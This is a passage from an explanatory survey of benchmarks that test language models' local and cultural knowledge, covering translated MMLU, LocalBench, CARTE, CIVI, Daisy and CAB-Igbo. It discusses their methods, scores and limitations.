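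Most languages have no large collection of local exam questions, so developers often translate an English test. The usual choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2021 with 57 subjects, including high-school US history. When Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) built *Global MMLU*, a version in 42 languages, they had people label 2,850 of the questions, 50 per subject, to examine how much of the test depends on a particular culture.

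Thellmann and colleagues classed 792 of these questions, or 27.8%, as culturally sensitive. They used a fairly broad rule, which counts a question as sensitive unless more than half of its annotators thought that answering it took no cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. An even split therefore makes a question sensitive. About 75% of the individual votes were for "none", 14% for regional knowledge and 10% for cultural knowledge.

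The 27.8% covers questions that assume knowledge of any place, so it is an upper limit on the share that assumes Western knowledge. Many of those questions probably do. When Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2 apply the same labels, it repeatedly missed terms from Western philosophy, regional idioms such as "blue-collar", and details that imply a US setting, such as miles, Fahrenheit and dollars. They had to point these cues out in its instructions.

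A model may still need to know how an American court works to score well on such questions in Danish translation, and translating them doesn't add any questions about the Danish parliament. The translated test measures what people in English-speaking countries expect one another to know.

Translation can also damage questions that have no local content. Thellmann and colleagues cite a question-by-question study of MMLU in Spanish, which traced a significant share of models' errors to the translation, where technical terms had changed meaning and some answer options had become ambiguous. Translation can raise scores too, because translated text tends to be more regular than text by native speakers and may be easier for a model trained on a lot of translated material.

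In MultiLoKo, a benchmark with locally written questions in 31 languages, some models' scores on local and translated questions differed by more than 20 points.

### Predicting local results from translated tests

A flawed test can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. Thellmann and colleagues examined this in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. In each language, they ran 29 open models on MMLU questions translated by the translation service DeepL and on native tests. The models ranged from 0.4 to 123 billion parameters, and most came out in 2024 or 2025.

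They first compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on whether both tests rank the same model higher in each possible pair. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs on which the tests agree minus the share on which they disagree. With 29 models there are 406 pairs. If the tests agree on three quarters of them, tau is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

With such a wide range of models, a high tau is easy to get. A model with 70 billion parameters will beat one with 1 billion on nearly any test, including a bad one. The team therefore asked whether the translated test added anything to two simpler facts about a model: its size, and its score on Belebele, a reading test that exists in all five languages. For each native test, they fitted two equations across the 29 models:

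native score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × reading score

native score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × reading score + b₃ × translated MMLU score

R² is the share of the variation in native scores that an equation explains. If the translated test adds information, R² should be clearly higher for the second equation than for the first. The last column of the table shows how much the translated test explains of the variation that the first equation leaves unexplained.

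| Native test | Culturally sensitive | Kendall's tau | R² without translated test | R² with it | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and medical licensing exams | 14% | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.984 | 89% |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 69% | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.965 | 69% |
| Quizzes by Norway's public broadcaster | 86% | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.975 | 62% |
| Estonian school exams | 45% | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 53% |
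| INCLUDE, Estonian | 17% | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.877 | 32% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.960 | 18% |
| Open questions about Swedish people and events | 98% | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.388 | 5% |

The team repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one family of models each time, such as all the Llama models. For the first four tests, the translated score remained informative each time. The evidence was weaker for Estonian INCLUDE and the Danish tests, and there was no clear effect for the Swedish facts.

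The Danish test set, the most relevant to public services, consists of 668 questions from the official tests for citizenship or a residence permit. GPT-5.2 classified 558 of them as needing knowledge of the region. Translated MMLU contains almost no such questions, yet the two test sets ranked about 91% of model pairs in the same order.

Most of that agreement has little to do with MMLU. A model's size and its ability to read Danish account for 95% of the variation in its score on the Danish tests. Translated MMLU adds less than one percentage point, and this contribution is no longer statistically significant without the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models. However, the contribution of the Danish translation became clear when the team also took account of each model's score on MMLU in English.

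Someone choosing a model for a Danish public office would normally pick from the best few, where the two rankings agreed less. Only three of the five best models on translated MMLU were also among the five best on the Danish tests. Rankings are also of little use for judging how accurate a model is, since one that comes first on both tests could still give a new resident the wrong answer about voting rights.

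Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test works best when its content overlaps with the native test's. The two ends of the table fit this well. MMLU covers medicine, as the Swedish licensing exams do, but has nothing that corresponds to questions about Swedish personalities.

The tests in the middle of the table fit the pattern less well. Translated MMLU predicted scores on the Norwegian quizzes, which are full of local content, better than scores on the Estonian part of INCLUDE, which has little. This may be partly because the Estonian test has only 224 questions, which makes its scores noisy. Across the six multiple-choice tests, the link between the amount of local content and how well translated MMLU predicts scores is not statistically significant.

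The Swedish facts test is also the only one without answer options, so its results may be hard to predict because of its format, its content or both. None of the 29 models is a leading commercial assistant, so the study shows little about how to choose among them.

### Asking about a place in two languages

A translated test keeps the content and changes the language. Researchers can also use translation to study local knowledge, by asking the same question about a place in English and in the local language. If a model answers correctly in only one language, it must have the fact stored but be unable to retrieve it when asked in the other.

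Studies disagree on whether models answer questions about a country better in its own language or in English. BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark by Myung, Lee and colleagues, covers everyday life in 16 countries or regions. The scores of GPT-4, a 2023 model, differed by up to 57 points between places. Models did better in the local language when it had plenty of digital text, and better in English when the local language was low-resource. XNationQA, a 2025 benchmark of facts about different countries, found that models often knew more about a country when asked in English than in its main language, but CulturALL found an advantage for the local language.

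All these comparisons use plain accuracy, so they can't separate a model's knowledge of Nepal from its skill in Nepali. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang et al.) tries to separate the two by measuring a model's general weakness in the language and subtracting it.

The questions come in two sets. The general set consists of the 2,058 Global-MMLU questions that need no local knowledge, in English and 13 other languages, including French, Chinese, Nepali and Telugu. The local set contains questions, mostly from exams, about places where these languages are spoken. The local questions for eight of the 13 languages come from INCLUDE, and those for the other five come from larger national collections. The number of local questions per language ranges from 73 for Japanese and 75 for Polish to 1,000 each for Chinese, Hindi and Korean.

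Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English. Native speakers rated the translations and judged whether each question depended on local knowledge, and only well-translated questions that did were kept. The team tested 79 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and excluded any that scored 35% or less on at least one part of the test.

### Correcting for general skill in a language

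The two sets contain different questions, so their accuracies can't simply be subtracted. A drop from 90% to 80% is a bigger change in ability than one from 55% to 45%, because the first doubles the number of errors and the second raises it by less than a quarter. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the Rasch model, a method from educational testing. It assumes that

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ turns any number into a probability, as in the DPO formula. Each model has four abilities, one for each combination of question set and language. Each question has one difficulty, which is the same in both languages. A computer finds the values of θ and b that best fit all the answers from all the models.

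The difference between two abilities is then a difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, the drop from 90% to 80% is −0.81 and the drop from 55% to 45% is −0.40. The correction itself takes three steps:

1. On the general questions, subtract the ability in English from the ability in the local language. This is the general gap, a measure of how much weaker the model is in that language.
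2. Do the same on the local questions to get the local gap.
3. Subtract the general gap from the local gap. What remains is the advantage of the local language on local questions, apart from general skill.

The table below shows the general-purpose models' average results for Greek. The right-hand column expresses each gap as the chance a model has of answering a question correctly in Greek if it would get the same question right half the time in English.

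| | Gap between Greek and English | Chance of a correct answer in Greek |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | −0.77 | 32% |
| Questions about Greece | −0.26 | 44% |
| Questions about Greece, corrected | −0.26 − (−0.77) = +0.51 | 62% |

A model that gets 50% of the questions about Greece right in English gets only 44% right in Greek. If its weak Greek had hurt it as much here as on the general questions, it would have got 32% right, so something about asking in Greek made up for most of the loss. If the model were as good at Greek as it is at English, it would get an estimated 62% right in Greek, 12 percentage points more than in English.

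The same thing happens in most of the other languages. Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how much digital text they have:

| Languages | General gap | Local gap | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

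The local gap reproduces BLEnD's result, in which models score higher in English when the local language has little text and higher in the local language when it has a lot. The corrected figure does not show this trend. According to this analysis, models score higher in English than in Nepali or Bengali because they are bad at those two languages, even though their knowledge of Nepal and Bangladesh is easier to reach in the local language. XNationQA's findings could have the same cause.

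The uncorrected gap is more useful to someone who wants a correct answer, because a model's weak Nepali affects the answers its users get. The four commercial models from 2025 and 2026 have the smallest general weakness in languages other than English. Their uncorrected scores on the local questions were higher in the local language than in English for most of the 13 languages. The older advice to ask in English therefore applies mainly to smaller models.

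Five models, each adapted to one language, also did better in that language on local questions. The Greek model Krikri had a local gap of +0.39, compared with the average of −0.26, and its general gap narrowed to −0.44. The corrected advantage grew for the two Greek models and the Polish one but shrank slightly for the Persian and Arabic models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Greek and Polish models gained knowledge from their training, while the Persian and Arabic models mostly learned to handle the language better.

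The local gap also seems to depend on where a model was built. On questions about China, models built in China had an average local gap of +1.07 in favour of Chinese, compared with +0.28 for all other models. The method compares each model only with itself, so a model that did badly on China in English would also have a large gap. The result therefore doesn't show that Chinese models know more about China.

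### How far the correction can be trusted

The native speakers who checked the translations found serious errors in only 0.1% of the Greek questions but in 7% of the Nepali ones, and the team removed these. This gives some support to the assumption that a question is equally difficult in both languages. But a faithful translation can still be harder than the original. A model may recognise a Greek ministry by its Greek name but not by an English name that hardly anyone uses.

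The direction of translation makes this more serious. Translators put the general questions from English into Greek and the local questions from Greek into English. If even a good translation makes a question slightly harder, performance in Greek will look worse than it is on the general questions and better than it is on the local ones. The subtraction then adds these two errors instead of cancelling them.

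A small effect would be enough. If translation lowered the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 44%, it would change each gap by about 0.25 and account for the whole Greek advantage of 0.51. Memorisation could add to the problem. English MMLU has been on the web for years, and many of the local exams are probably there too in their original languages, so models may have seen each set of questions in the language in which they now answer it best.

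The study arguably set out to measure some of this. If a model recognises a ministry only by its Greek name, its knowledge of that ministry is easier to reach in Greek. But the knowledge needed for the general questions is also easier to reach in English, partly because those questions came from English. The gap on the general questions therefore reflects more than weak Greek, and subtracting all of it corrects too much.

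It is therefore plausible that models do better on local questions in the local language than their general skill would predict, but the size of this advantage is uncertain. The estimates for Japanese and Polish are even less certain because each is based on fewer than 80 local questions.

When a model fails in both languages, the method also can't show whether it never learned the fact or can't retrieve it in either language. Better skill in Nepali would help only in the second case. A set of general questions first written in Nepali, with English translations, would help show how much more knowledge models could use if their Nepali were better. If models did nearly as well on those questions in Nepali as in English, much of what now looks like weak Nepali would be an effect of translation.

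## Counties and regions: differences inside one country

A model can do well on questions about a country and much worse on questions about one of its regions. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on France as a whole and on each of its 13 regions in Europe. Luciole 23B, a French model from 2026 and the best open model in the test, got 88.7% of the national questions right but only 65.0% of those about Centre-Val de Loire, a region south of Paris.

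A national benchmark with few local questions won't reveal such a gap. If a tenth of the questions are local, a model that answers 30% of those and 95% of the rest correctly still scores 88.5% overall.

This matters for local government because residents deal with local offices for many things. In most US states, couples apply to a county office for a marriage licence, and counties also run elections and record property sales. A wrong answer may be the correct rule for a neighbouring place, as in Feng's Medicaid test. Customs also vary within countries. *Common to Whom?* (2026) concludes that everyday cultural knowledge in India is regional rather than national.

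### LocalBench: 526 US counties

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) contains 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 states. Of these, 6,120 come from official statistics: 34 figures for each of 180 counties, split equally among urban, suburban and rural. Half of these questions ask for a figure and half compare two counties. Another 4,000 come from local Reddit forums between January 2024 and March 2025, and 4,662 come from local news articles published in 2020 and 2021.

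OpenAI's o3 wrote the Reddit and news questions, and a smaller model sent faulty ones back for up to three more attempts. One published question is about the year (2005) when a research programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier in Glacier National Park. The news report behind it is tagged Missoula County, but the park is further north, so some questions may be about places near a county rather than in it.

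The benchmark sorts questions into seven dimensions, taken from a theory of what makes someone a local:

| Dimension | Questions | From statistics | Example of a statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place interaction | 1,330 | 180 | Share of working residents with a job in the county |
| Temporal presence | 2,907 | 1,260 | Median year in which homeowners moved in |
| Cultural understanding | 1,435 | 720 | Share of religious adherents who are Southern Baptists |
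| Environmental cognition | 1,739 | 540 | Share of cropland that farmers fertilise |
| Local knowledge (in a narrower sense) | 3,855 | 1,620 | Number of public libraries |
| Emotional connection | 838 | 720 | Number of residents reporting "American" ancestry |
| Social and community engagement | 2,678 | 1,080 | Votes cast in the 2020 presidential election |

Few residents could give any of these figures. Some of the labels also fit poorly, since 86% of the questions on emotional connection come from statistics such as ancestry.

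LocalBench has no separate dimension for local governance. Questions on the subject come mostly from the news articles, and many probably fall under community engagement. One question that Gao and colleagues gave o3 as a good example was which consulting firm a city had hired to evaluate its zoning. A resident who wants to build a garage needs the zoning rule itself, and LocalBench provides little evidence about whether models know such rules.

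The team tested 11 models, two of them also with web search. All date from 2025 except GPT-4o (2024). GPT-4o mini judged the non-numerical answers and agreed with people on 96% of a sample of 200. A numerical answer had to be within 2% of the correct figure, so for a median income of $60,000 it could be off by $1,200. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Non-numerical, correct | Numerical, correct | Numerical, answered |
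|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8 | 12.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7 | 8.4 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 7.1 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6 | 15.5 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 6.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.0 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.7 | 4.9 | 99.1 |
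| Qwen3 14B | 27.5 | 4.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.3 | 6.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.9 | 3.1 | 75.2 |

The non-numerical scores may overstate the models' ability. If they include the 3,060 comparisons between counties, about a quarter of the questions may have had only two plausible answers, "higher" and "lower".

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same numerical score, but GPT-4o is safer. It declined to answer most of the questions and gave a wrong figure for about a third, while GPT-4.1 gave a wrong figure for 94%.

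Gao and colleagues argue that current model designs are poorly suited to local statistics, partly because the largest Qwen3 model did no better than much smaller ones on the non-numerical questions. But they didn't test any other design. A simpler explanation is that the figure for a county's fertilised cropland appears in very few documents, so a model of any size is unlikely to learn it.

LocalBench also reports no scores by dimension or for rural and urban counties separately, although its questions are labelled for both. There appear to be no LocalBench scores for models from 2026.

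### What web search changed in LocalBench

According to the paper's summary, web search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points and reduced GPT's by 11.4. The Gemini figure appears to come from comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself gained 4.3 points from search on the non-numerical questions and nothing on the numerical ones.

Search lowered GPT-4.1's score only on the non-numerical questions, and raised its score on the numerical ones from 6.2% to 15.5%. This may be because official statistics are on public websites, while the answer to a question from a Reddit thread may exist only in that thread. With search, GPT-4.1 left 7% of the non-numerical questions unanswered, but it also gave more wrong answers, so the unanswered questions can't explain the whole loss. The paper doesn't report how often the searches found a page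 with the answer.

### CARTE: the 13 regions of France

*CARTE* has 3,132 multiple-choice questions in 12 subjects, and 141 of the questions are about the whole country. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from French documents, with wrong options from other French or European regions. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the original 4,354 questions and judged 88.8% of those correct, 7.2% incorrect and the rest uncertain. Claude Opus 5 then screened the remaining questions, using the volunteers' verdicts and comments as a guide.

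One of the harder questions is which territory, annexed in 1768, kept using Italian in notarial records until the mid-19th century. The options are Corsica (the correct answer), Savoy, the County of Nice, Lorraine and "I don't know". Knowing that Italian was once an official language in parts of what is now south-eastern France rules out only Lorraine. Choosing among the other three also requires knowing that France annexed Savoy and Nice in 1860. If the question were instead which country annexed Corsica in 1768, with Spain, Austria and Britain as the other options, a vague association between Corsica and France would be enough.

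Regional facts can also be easy if they are famous. Most models knew which Breton forest legend links to Merlin (Brocéliande).

Almeida Carneiro and colleagues tested 32 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, released between 2022 and 2026. The table shows the results in percent correct, without sample questions in the prompt:

| Region | Questions | Average of 32 models | Luciole 23B |
|---|---|---|---|
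| France as a whole | 141 | 68.0 | 88.7 |
| Île-de-France (Paris) | 324 | 63.5 | 81.2 |
| Corsica | 107 | 60.2 | 77.6 |
| Grand Est | 246 | 59.2 | 77.2 |
| Brittany | 200 | 57.3 | 79.0 |
| Hauts-de-France | 190 | 57.3 | 81.6 |
| Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes | 327 | 54.5 | 76.1 |
| Bourgogne-Franche-Comté | 329 | 54.4 | 72.9 |
| Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur | 331 | 54.3 | 70.1 |
| Nouvelle-Aquitaine | 240 | 53.1 | 74.2 |
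| Normandy | 204 | 53.1 | 73.0 |
| Pays de la Loire | 144 | 52.8 | 72.2 |
| Occitanie | 212 | 51.9 | 72.2 |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 137 | 51.7 | 65.0 |

With so few questions per region, a difference of 2 or 3 points could be chance, but the gap between Île-de-France and the lowest regions is too large for chance to explain.

The models did best on institutions and governance, averaging 68.2%, followed by society at 62.0%. Infrastructure, language, culture and the environment averaged between 57% and 60%. The other six subjects (economy, transport, history, agriculture, spatial planning and demography) averaged between 50% and 54%.

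The mix of subjects varies by region. Institutions make up 18% of the national questions but only 4% of those on Centre-Val de Loire, where demography accounts for 15%. However, this explains little of the 16-point gap between their scores. If models had scored their average for each subject everywhere, they would have scored about 59% on the national questions and about 56% on those on Centre-Val de Loire, a difference of 3 points.

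Across the 32 models, scores rose by about 28 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, though the models also differ in age and training data. Within the Luciole family, the score rose from 42.4% with 1 billion parameters to 70.1% with 8 billion and 75.6% with 23 billion.

Models built mainly for French did no better as a group than general multilingual models of similar size on 220 questions about regional French words and usage. The researchers suggest that regional varieties may be as scarce in French training data as in multilingual data.

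Three commercial models from 2026 did much better than the open ones. Averaged over runs with and without sample questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.2%, GLM-5.3-Flash 86.5% and GLM-5.3 85.4%, compared with 75.6% for Luciole 23B. Gemini may have had an advantage because an earlier model in its family wrote the questions. The team gives no regional scores for these three, so it isn't clear whether they still answer questions about Paris more accurately than questions about Centre-Val de Loire.

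*CARTE* is better for comparing places because each region has at least 107 questions. LocalBench has an average of 28 per county, too few to judge how well a model does on any one county. But LocalBench requires models to produce an answer rather than recognise one, and it covers much smaller places. Occitanie, one of *CARTE*'s regions, has about six million people, and a model that can answer questions about the region's main industries may be unable to answer any about a particular town hall.

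### Population, wealth or online text

Neither team measured how much text exists about each place, and only the *CARTE* team attributes low scores to a lack of it. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues note that the regions rank in a similar order for French, European and general models, and conclude that the order reflects coverage in pretraining data. But all the models answered the same questions, so every group would also have scored lower on Centre-Val de Loire if the questions about it were harder.

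Population doesn't explain the French results well. Corsica, with about 350,000 people, comes second among the regions, and Occitanie comes second to last. Corsica may be easier because its language and history set it apart from the other options. Wealth doesn't explain the results well either, since Hauts-de-France is one of the poorer regions but scores higher than the much richer Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes.

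Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tested such explanations directly, though for restaurants rather than public services. They asked five models to recommend restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods across five US cities, and 31.1% of the restaurants named did not exist. Invented restaurants were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, fewer Yelp reviews, fewer graduates and lower population density. With these factors held constant, neighbourhoods with higher incomes had more invented restaurants. The number of reviews is a fairly direct measure of how much online text there is about a neighbourhood, so this is better evidence for the text explanation than either benchmark offers, but it is only a correlation.

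Evidence from whole countries is mixed. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), models answering in English did 30 points worse on Nigeria than on Britain or the United States. The British and American scores were within a point of each other, even though far more online text is about the United States, so the study concludes that online prominence can't be the cause of the Nigerian gap. That seems too strong, because extra text may stop helping once a country has plenty, and Nigeria may be below that level. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning, found that models answering from memory did 1 to 6 points better on high-income regions. The gap grew when the researchers supplied the relevant facts, but they had about twice as many facts to supply for those regions.

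### Which facts a model should look up

It makes more sense for a model to look up most of the figures in LocalBench than to memorise them. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so 34 figures for each would come to over 100,000 numbers, many of which change every year. Fees, office hours and deadlines are also better looked up. When a model looks something up, the user can also check the source, as with GOV.UK Chat.

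*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well models answer questions about local government. It tests ten models from 2025 and 2026 on 4,097 questions from government web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. Each question has eight options, and a model must select all the correct ones and no others. Even with web search, average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3% overall. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions.

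Search raised accuracy by an average of 10 points over answering from memory, while a single retrieval step added less than 1 point. To find out why the remaining answers were wrong, Liu and colleagues gave each model the correct page for every question it had failed. The models then got fewer than 5% of these questions wrong, so they could nearly always use the right page when they had it.

In the original runs, the models didn't search at all in 34.5% of failures, and searched without finding the right page in 37.6%. In about another quarter, the search found the right page but the model still chose a wrong answer, possibly because other pages in the results misled it. So always searching is not enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for nearly every question and still had the lowest score of the ten models, 45.5%.

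Models also need to detect when a search is needed. Most searched more often for local questions than for federal ones, and GPT-5.2 Chat searched for 81% of local questions but only 19% of federal ones. But Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 28% of local questions, and the ones it answered from memory were no easier for it than the rest.

A council can avoid part of this problem by giving the model the council's own pages instead of relying on the open web. Chen and colleagues found that web search significantly reduced the number of invented restaurants in only two of the five cities, but a list of 100 real restaurants per neighbourhood almost eliminated them. However, the models never recommended 41.5% of the listed restaurants across all the requests. An assistant with a complete list of a county's support services could likewise keep suggesting the same few.

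Some information still has to be in the model, such as which rules vary by county, so that it can ask where the user lives. It also has to detect when a page is about a neighboring county. Unwritten customs are also hard to look up, as the poor results of web search on social norms in *CARE* suggest.

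## Denmark and Igbo: testing without answer options

Most of the benchmarks described so far, including *CARTE*, let a model choose its answer from a list. Three projects from 2026 test free-form answers instead. Daisy covers Danish cultural heritage, CAB-Igbo covers the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria, and *MSQA* covers 11 languages.

### What answer options give away

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by recognising which options are wrong. Suppose a test has four options per question, and the model can answer 20% of the questions without seeing the options. On the rest, it rules out two options because they describe another country's customs, then guesses between the other two. On average, it scores 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. If it could rule out all three wrong options, it would score 100%.

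The options alone can also give away the answer. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question, as a program did with CulturalBench. When models had to write their own answers, and another model compared these with a reference answer, the rankings of several models changed significantly. Multiple choice can therefore mislead even people who only want to compare models.

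Multiple-choice tests can hide that a model has lost the ability to write an answer. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Danish and English model that processes text in two repeated cycles. With three cycles instead of two, its multiple-choice scores fell by an average of 7.1 points. Its scores on two tasks with free answers, solving mathematical word problems and correcting Danish grammar, fell by an average of 85.7 points, to almost zero. The tasks differ in subject as well as format, but the model could still choose from given answers when it could no longer write a usable one.

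### Daisy: questions from the Danish Culture Canon

In 2006 the Danish government published the Culture Canon, a list of 108 works that committees of experts chose to represent the country's heritage. The works range from an archaeological find from about 1300 BC to modern design and pop music. Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) used all but the works for children to build Daisy.

The team gave the Wikipedia page on each work to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, and had it write five questions with short answers. Where an entry in the canon was a group of works, they used a page for each work. The answers could not be yes or no, contain commas or offer alternatives. People then corrected or removed faulty question-answer pairs, which left 741.

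One question is when the rail link across the Great Belt, a strait in Denmark, opened. The answer is 1997, but three of the five models tested gave 1998, the year the road link opened. Other questions are about the dimensions of an artwork or the number of notes in a piece of music.

A program scores each answer by the words it shares with the reference answer, after removing punctuation and differences in capitalisation. The score is again F1, with precision and recall counted in words. This works well for years but less well for names:

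| Question | Reference answer | Model's answer | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the hymn "De levendes Land"? | Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig | N.F.S. Grundtvig | Yes | 33% |
| Who designed the Panton chair? | Verner Panton | Hanna Panton | No | 50% |

The answers are real, but the first reference answer is based on the assumption that the pair followed the instructions to Gemma, which required full names and used Grundtvig as the example. The tested models were instead told to give a person's name as Danish texts usually do, so a model that followed its instructions could lose marks for a correct answer.

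Nielsen and colleagues tested five open models from 2024 and 2025. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1 score, 26.8%, followed by GPT-OSS 120B (21.1%), Mistral Small 3.1 (20.2%), Gemma 3 27B (19.3%) and GPT-OSS 20B (11.2%). GPT-OSS 20B sometimes reasoned for more than 2,000 tokens without answering, and the team dropped those responses. Gemma had written the questions and answers itself, so it could find these facts when given a page that contained them, but it could rarely recall them without the page.

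Schneider-Kamp and colleagues provide newer scores, but only for small models. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Their own model, Mimir v1.5, scored 12.3%, compared with 10.8% for Apertus 8B, 8.5% for Qwen 3.5 9B and 7.3% for Ministral 3 8B. These figures are not comparable with the F1 scores, which give partial credit. There appear to be no published Daisy scores for the leading commercial models of 2026.

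### Whether low scores rule out contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's questions or answers, which can raise the model's score without making it more knowledgeable in general. Nielsen and colleagues criticise using Denmark's citizenship test as a benchmark because its questions and answer key are widely available online.

Daisy's answers are also online, on Wikipedia. The models' training data very likely included Danish Wikipedia, but they still did badly, which is evidence against the idea that exposure to the pages inflated their scores. The team suggests that the models had seen the facts but could not recall them because Danish material was too small a part of their training.

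Results from Mimir support the idea that exposure doesn't guarantee recall. Its developers turned Danish encyclopedia articles, book descriptions and reviews into questions and other tasks for part of its training data. In an audit of the first version, they gave the model the beginnings of passages from this data, and it reproduced the next 64 tokens exactly in 15 of about 2.7 million attempts.

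Low scores are still weak evidence against contamination, because a model that gets a quarter of the questions right may have memorised those answers. Memorising a fact such as who designed a chair is also little different from knowing it. A better reason to trust the original results is that all five models were released before the questions were published. Later models could have trained on the published questions, and the older models' low scores can't rule that out.

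Practice on similar material also seems to help. Mimir answered about 91 of the 741 questions correctly, while Qwen 3.5 9B answered about 63, even though Mimir has only 1.8 billion parameters, about a fifth as many. Mimir's training data included encyclopedia questions, which plausibly explains the difference. Training on such questions is legitimate, but it gives Mimir an advantage on a benchmark made from encyclopedia pages that it might not have on questions about everyday life. Several of Daisy's creators also worked on Mimir.

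The team also suggests that preference tuning may have made models too cautious to give specific answers. The published samples don't fit this explanation well. When asked who made the sculpture "Standing Woman", two models correctly named Astrid Noack, and the other three each confidently gave a different wrong name.

Some questions are unclear. One asks when Vor Frue Kirke (the Church of Our Lady) was built, but several Danish churches have that name. GPT-OSS 120B's answer, 1829, fits the cathedral in Copenhagen, while three other models gave medieval dates.

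### An official canon as the measure of a culture

A canon gives researchers a list they did not choose. Nielsen and colleagues prefer it to the citizenship test, which they see as a measure of civic knowledge. They also prefer it to the prompts in an earlier study, which 63 people wrote themselves. They object that some of those prompts invite stereotypes, such as one asking what Danes order at a café, and that others test practical or legal knowledge, such as one asking whether people may pick mushrooms in the forest.

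The mushroom question seems more useful than most of Daisy for testing an assistant that serves residents, because it asks about a rule that someone may need to follow. Fine art and pop music don't cover such rules. The canon also leaves out unwritten customs and anything after 2006. The team acknowledges that the canon favours works approved by institutions over everyday and minority culture, and describes Daisy as a test of one canon rather than of Danish culture as a whole.

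The committees' authority also covers only the choice of works, because Gemma selected which facts to ask about. Nielsen and colleagues argue that knowing the canon is real cultural competence rather than trivia, but a person can know and love a song without knowing how many notes it has. It would help to know how many of the questions Danish adults can answer, since native speakers in the *CARE* project could confidently answer few of the questions about Japanese entities.

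### CAB-Igbo: the same questions in two formats

About 30 million people speak Igbo, mostly in southern Nigeria. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions based on Igbo community sources instead of web pages. The questions cover food (73), festivals and religion (67), family and kinship (58), proverbs (38), social customs (35) and funerals (25). Native speakers checked each question for accuracy, language and cultural fit, and the team revised or removed any on which the speakers disagreed.

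Each question is written in English and Igbo, with a multiple-choice and a free-answer version in each language. The wrong options reflect particular misunderstandings. Some rely on Western assumptions, some substitute a Yoruba or Hausa custom for the Igbo one, some generalise about Africa, and some are superficial.

An expert Igbo linguist scored free answers to 59 of the questions from 0 to 2 on four qualities:

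- **Fidelity:** whether the answer is accurate and specific to Igbo culture.
- **Richness:** how much depth and cultural detail it has.
- **Language:** whether it is fluent and grammatical.
- **Pragmatic fit:** whether it suits the question and the situation.

This example shows how a model can pass a test in one format and fail it in the other. The proverb and the quoted option come from the benchmark, but the free answer and its scores are invented. The proverb, "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke", means that people share resources first among the extended family and then within the nuclear family.

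| | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The proverb and four options, one of them equal shares "disregarding family hierarchies" | The proverb alone |
| Model's answer | The option about sharing with the extended family first | "It teaches that a family that works together will prosper." |
| Score | Correct | Fidelity 0, richness 0, language 2, pragmatic fit 1 |

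The model can choose correctly without knowing the proverb. The full text of the Western option also includes "strictly" and "absolute egalitarianism", which hardly sound like a traditional saying.

The team tested eight models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The multiple-choice scores below are percentages for the whole benchmark, and the other columns are average scores out of 2 for the free answers in both languages:

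| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, Igbo | Fidelity | Language | Pragmatic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2 | 98.1 | 0.53 | 1.99 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 | 91.1 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
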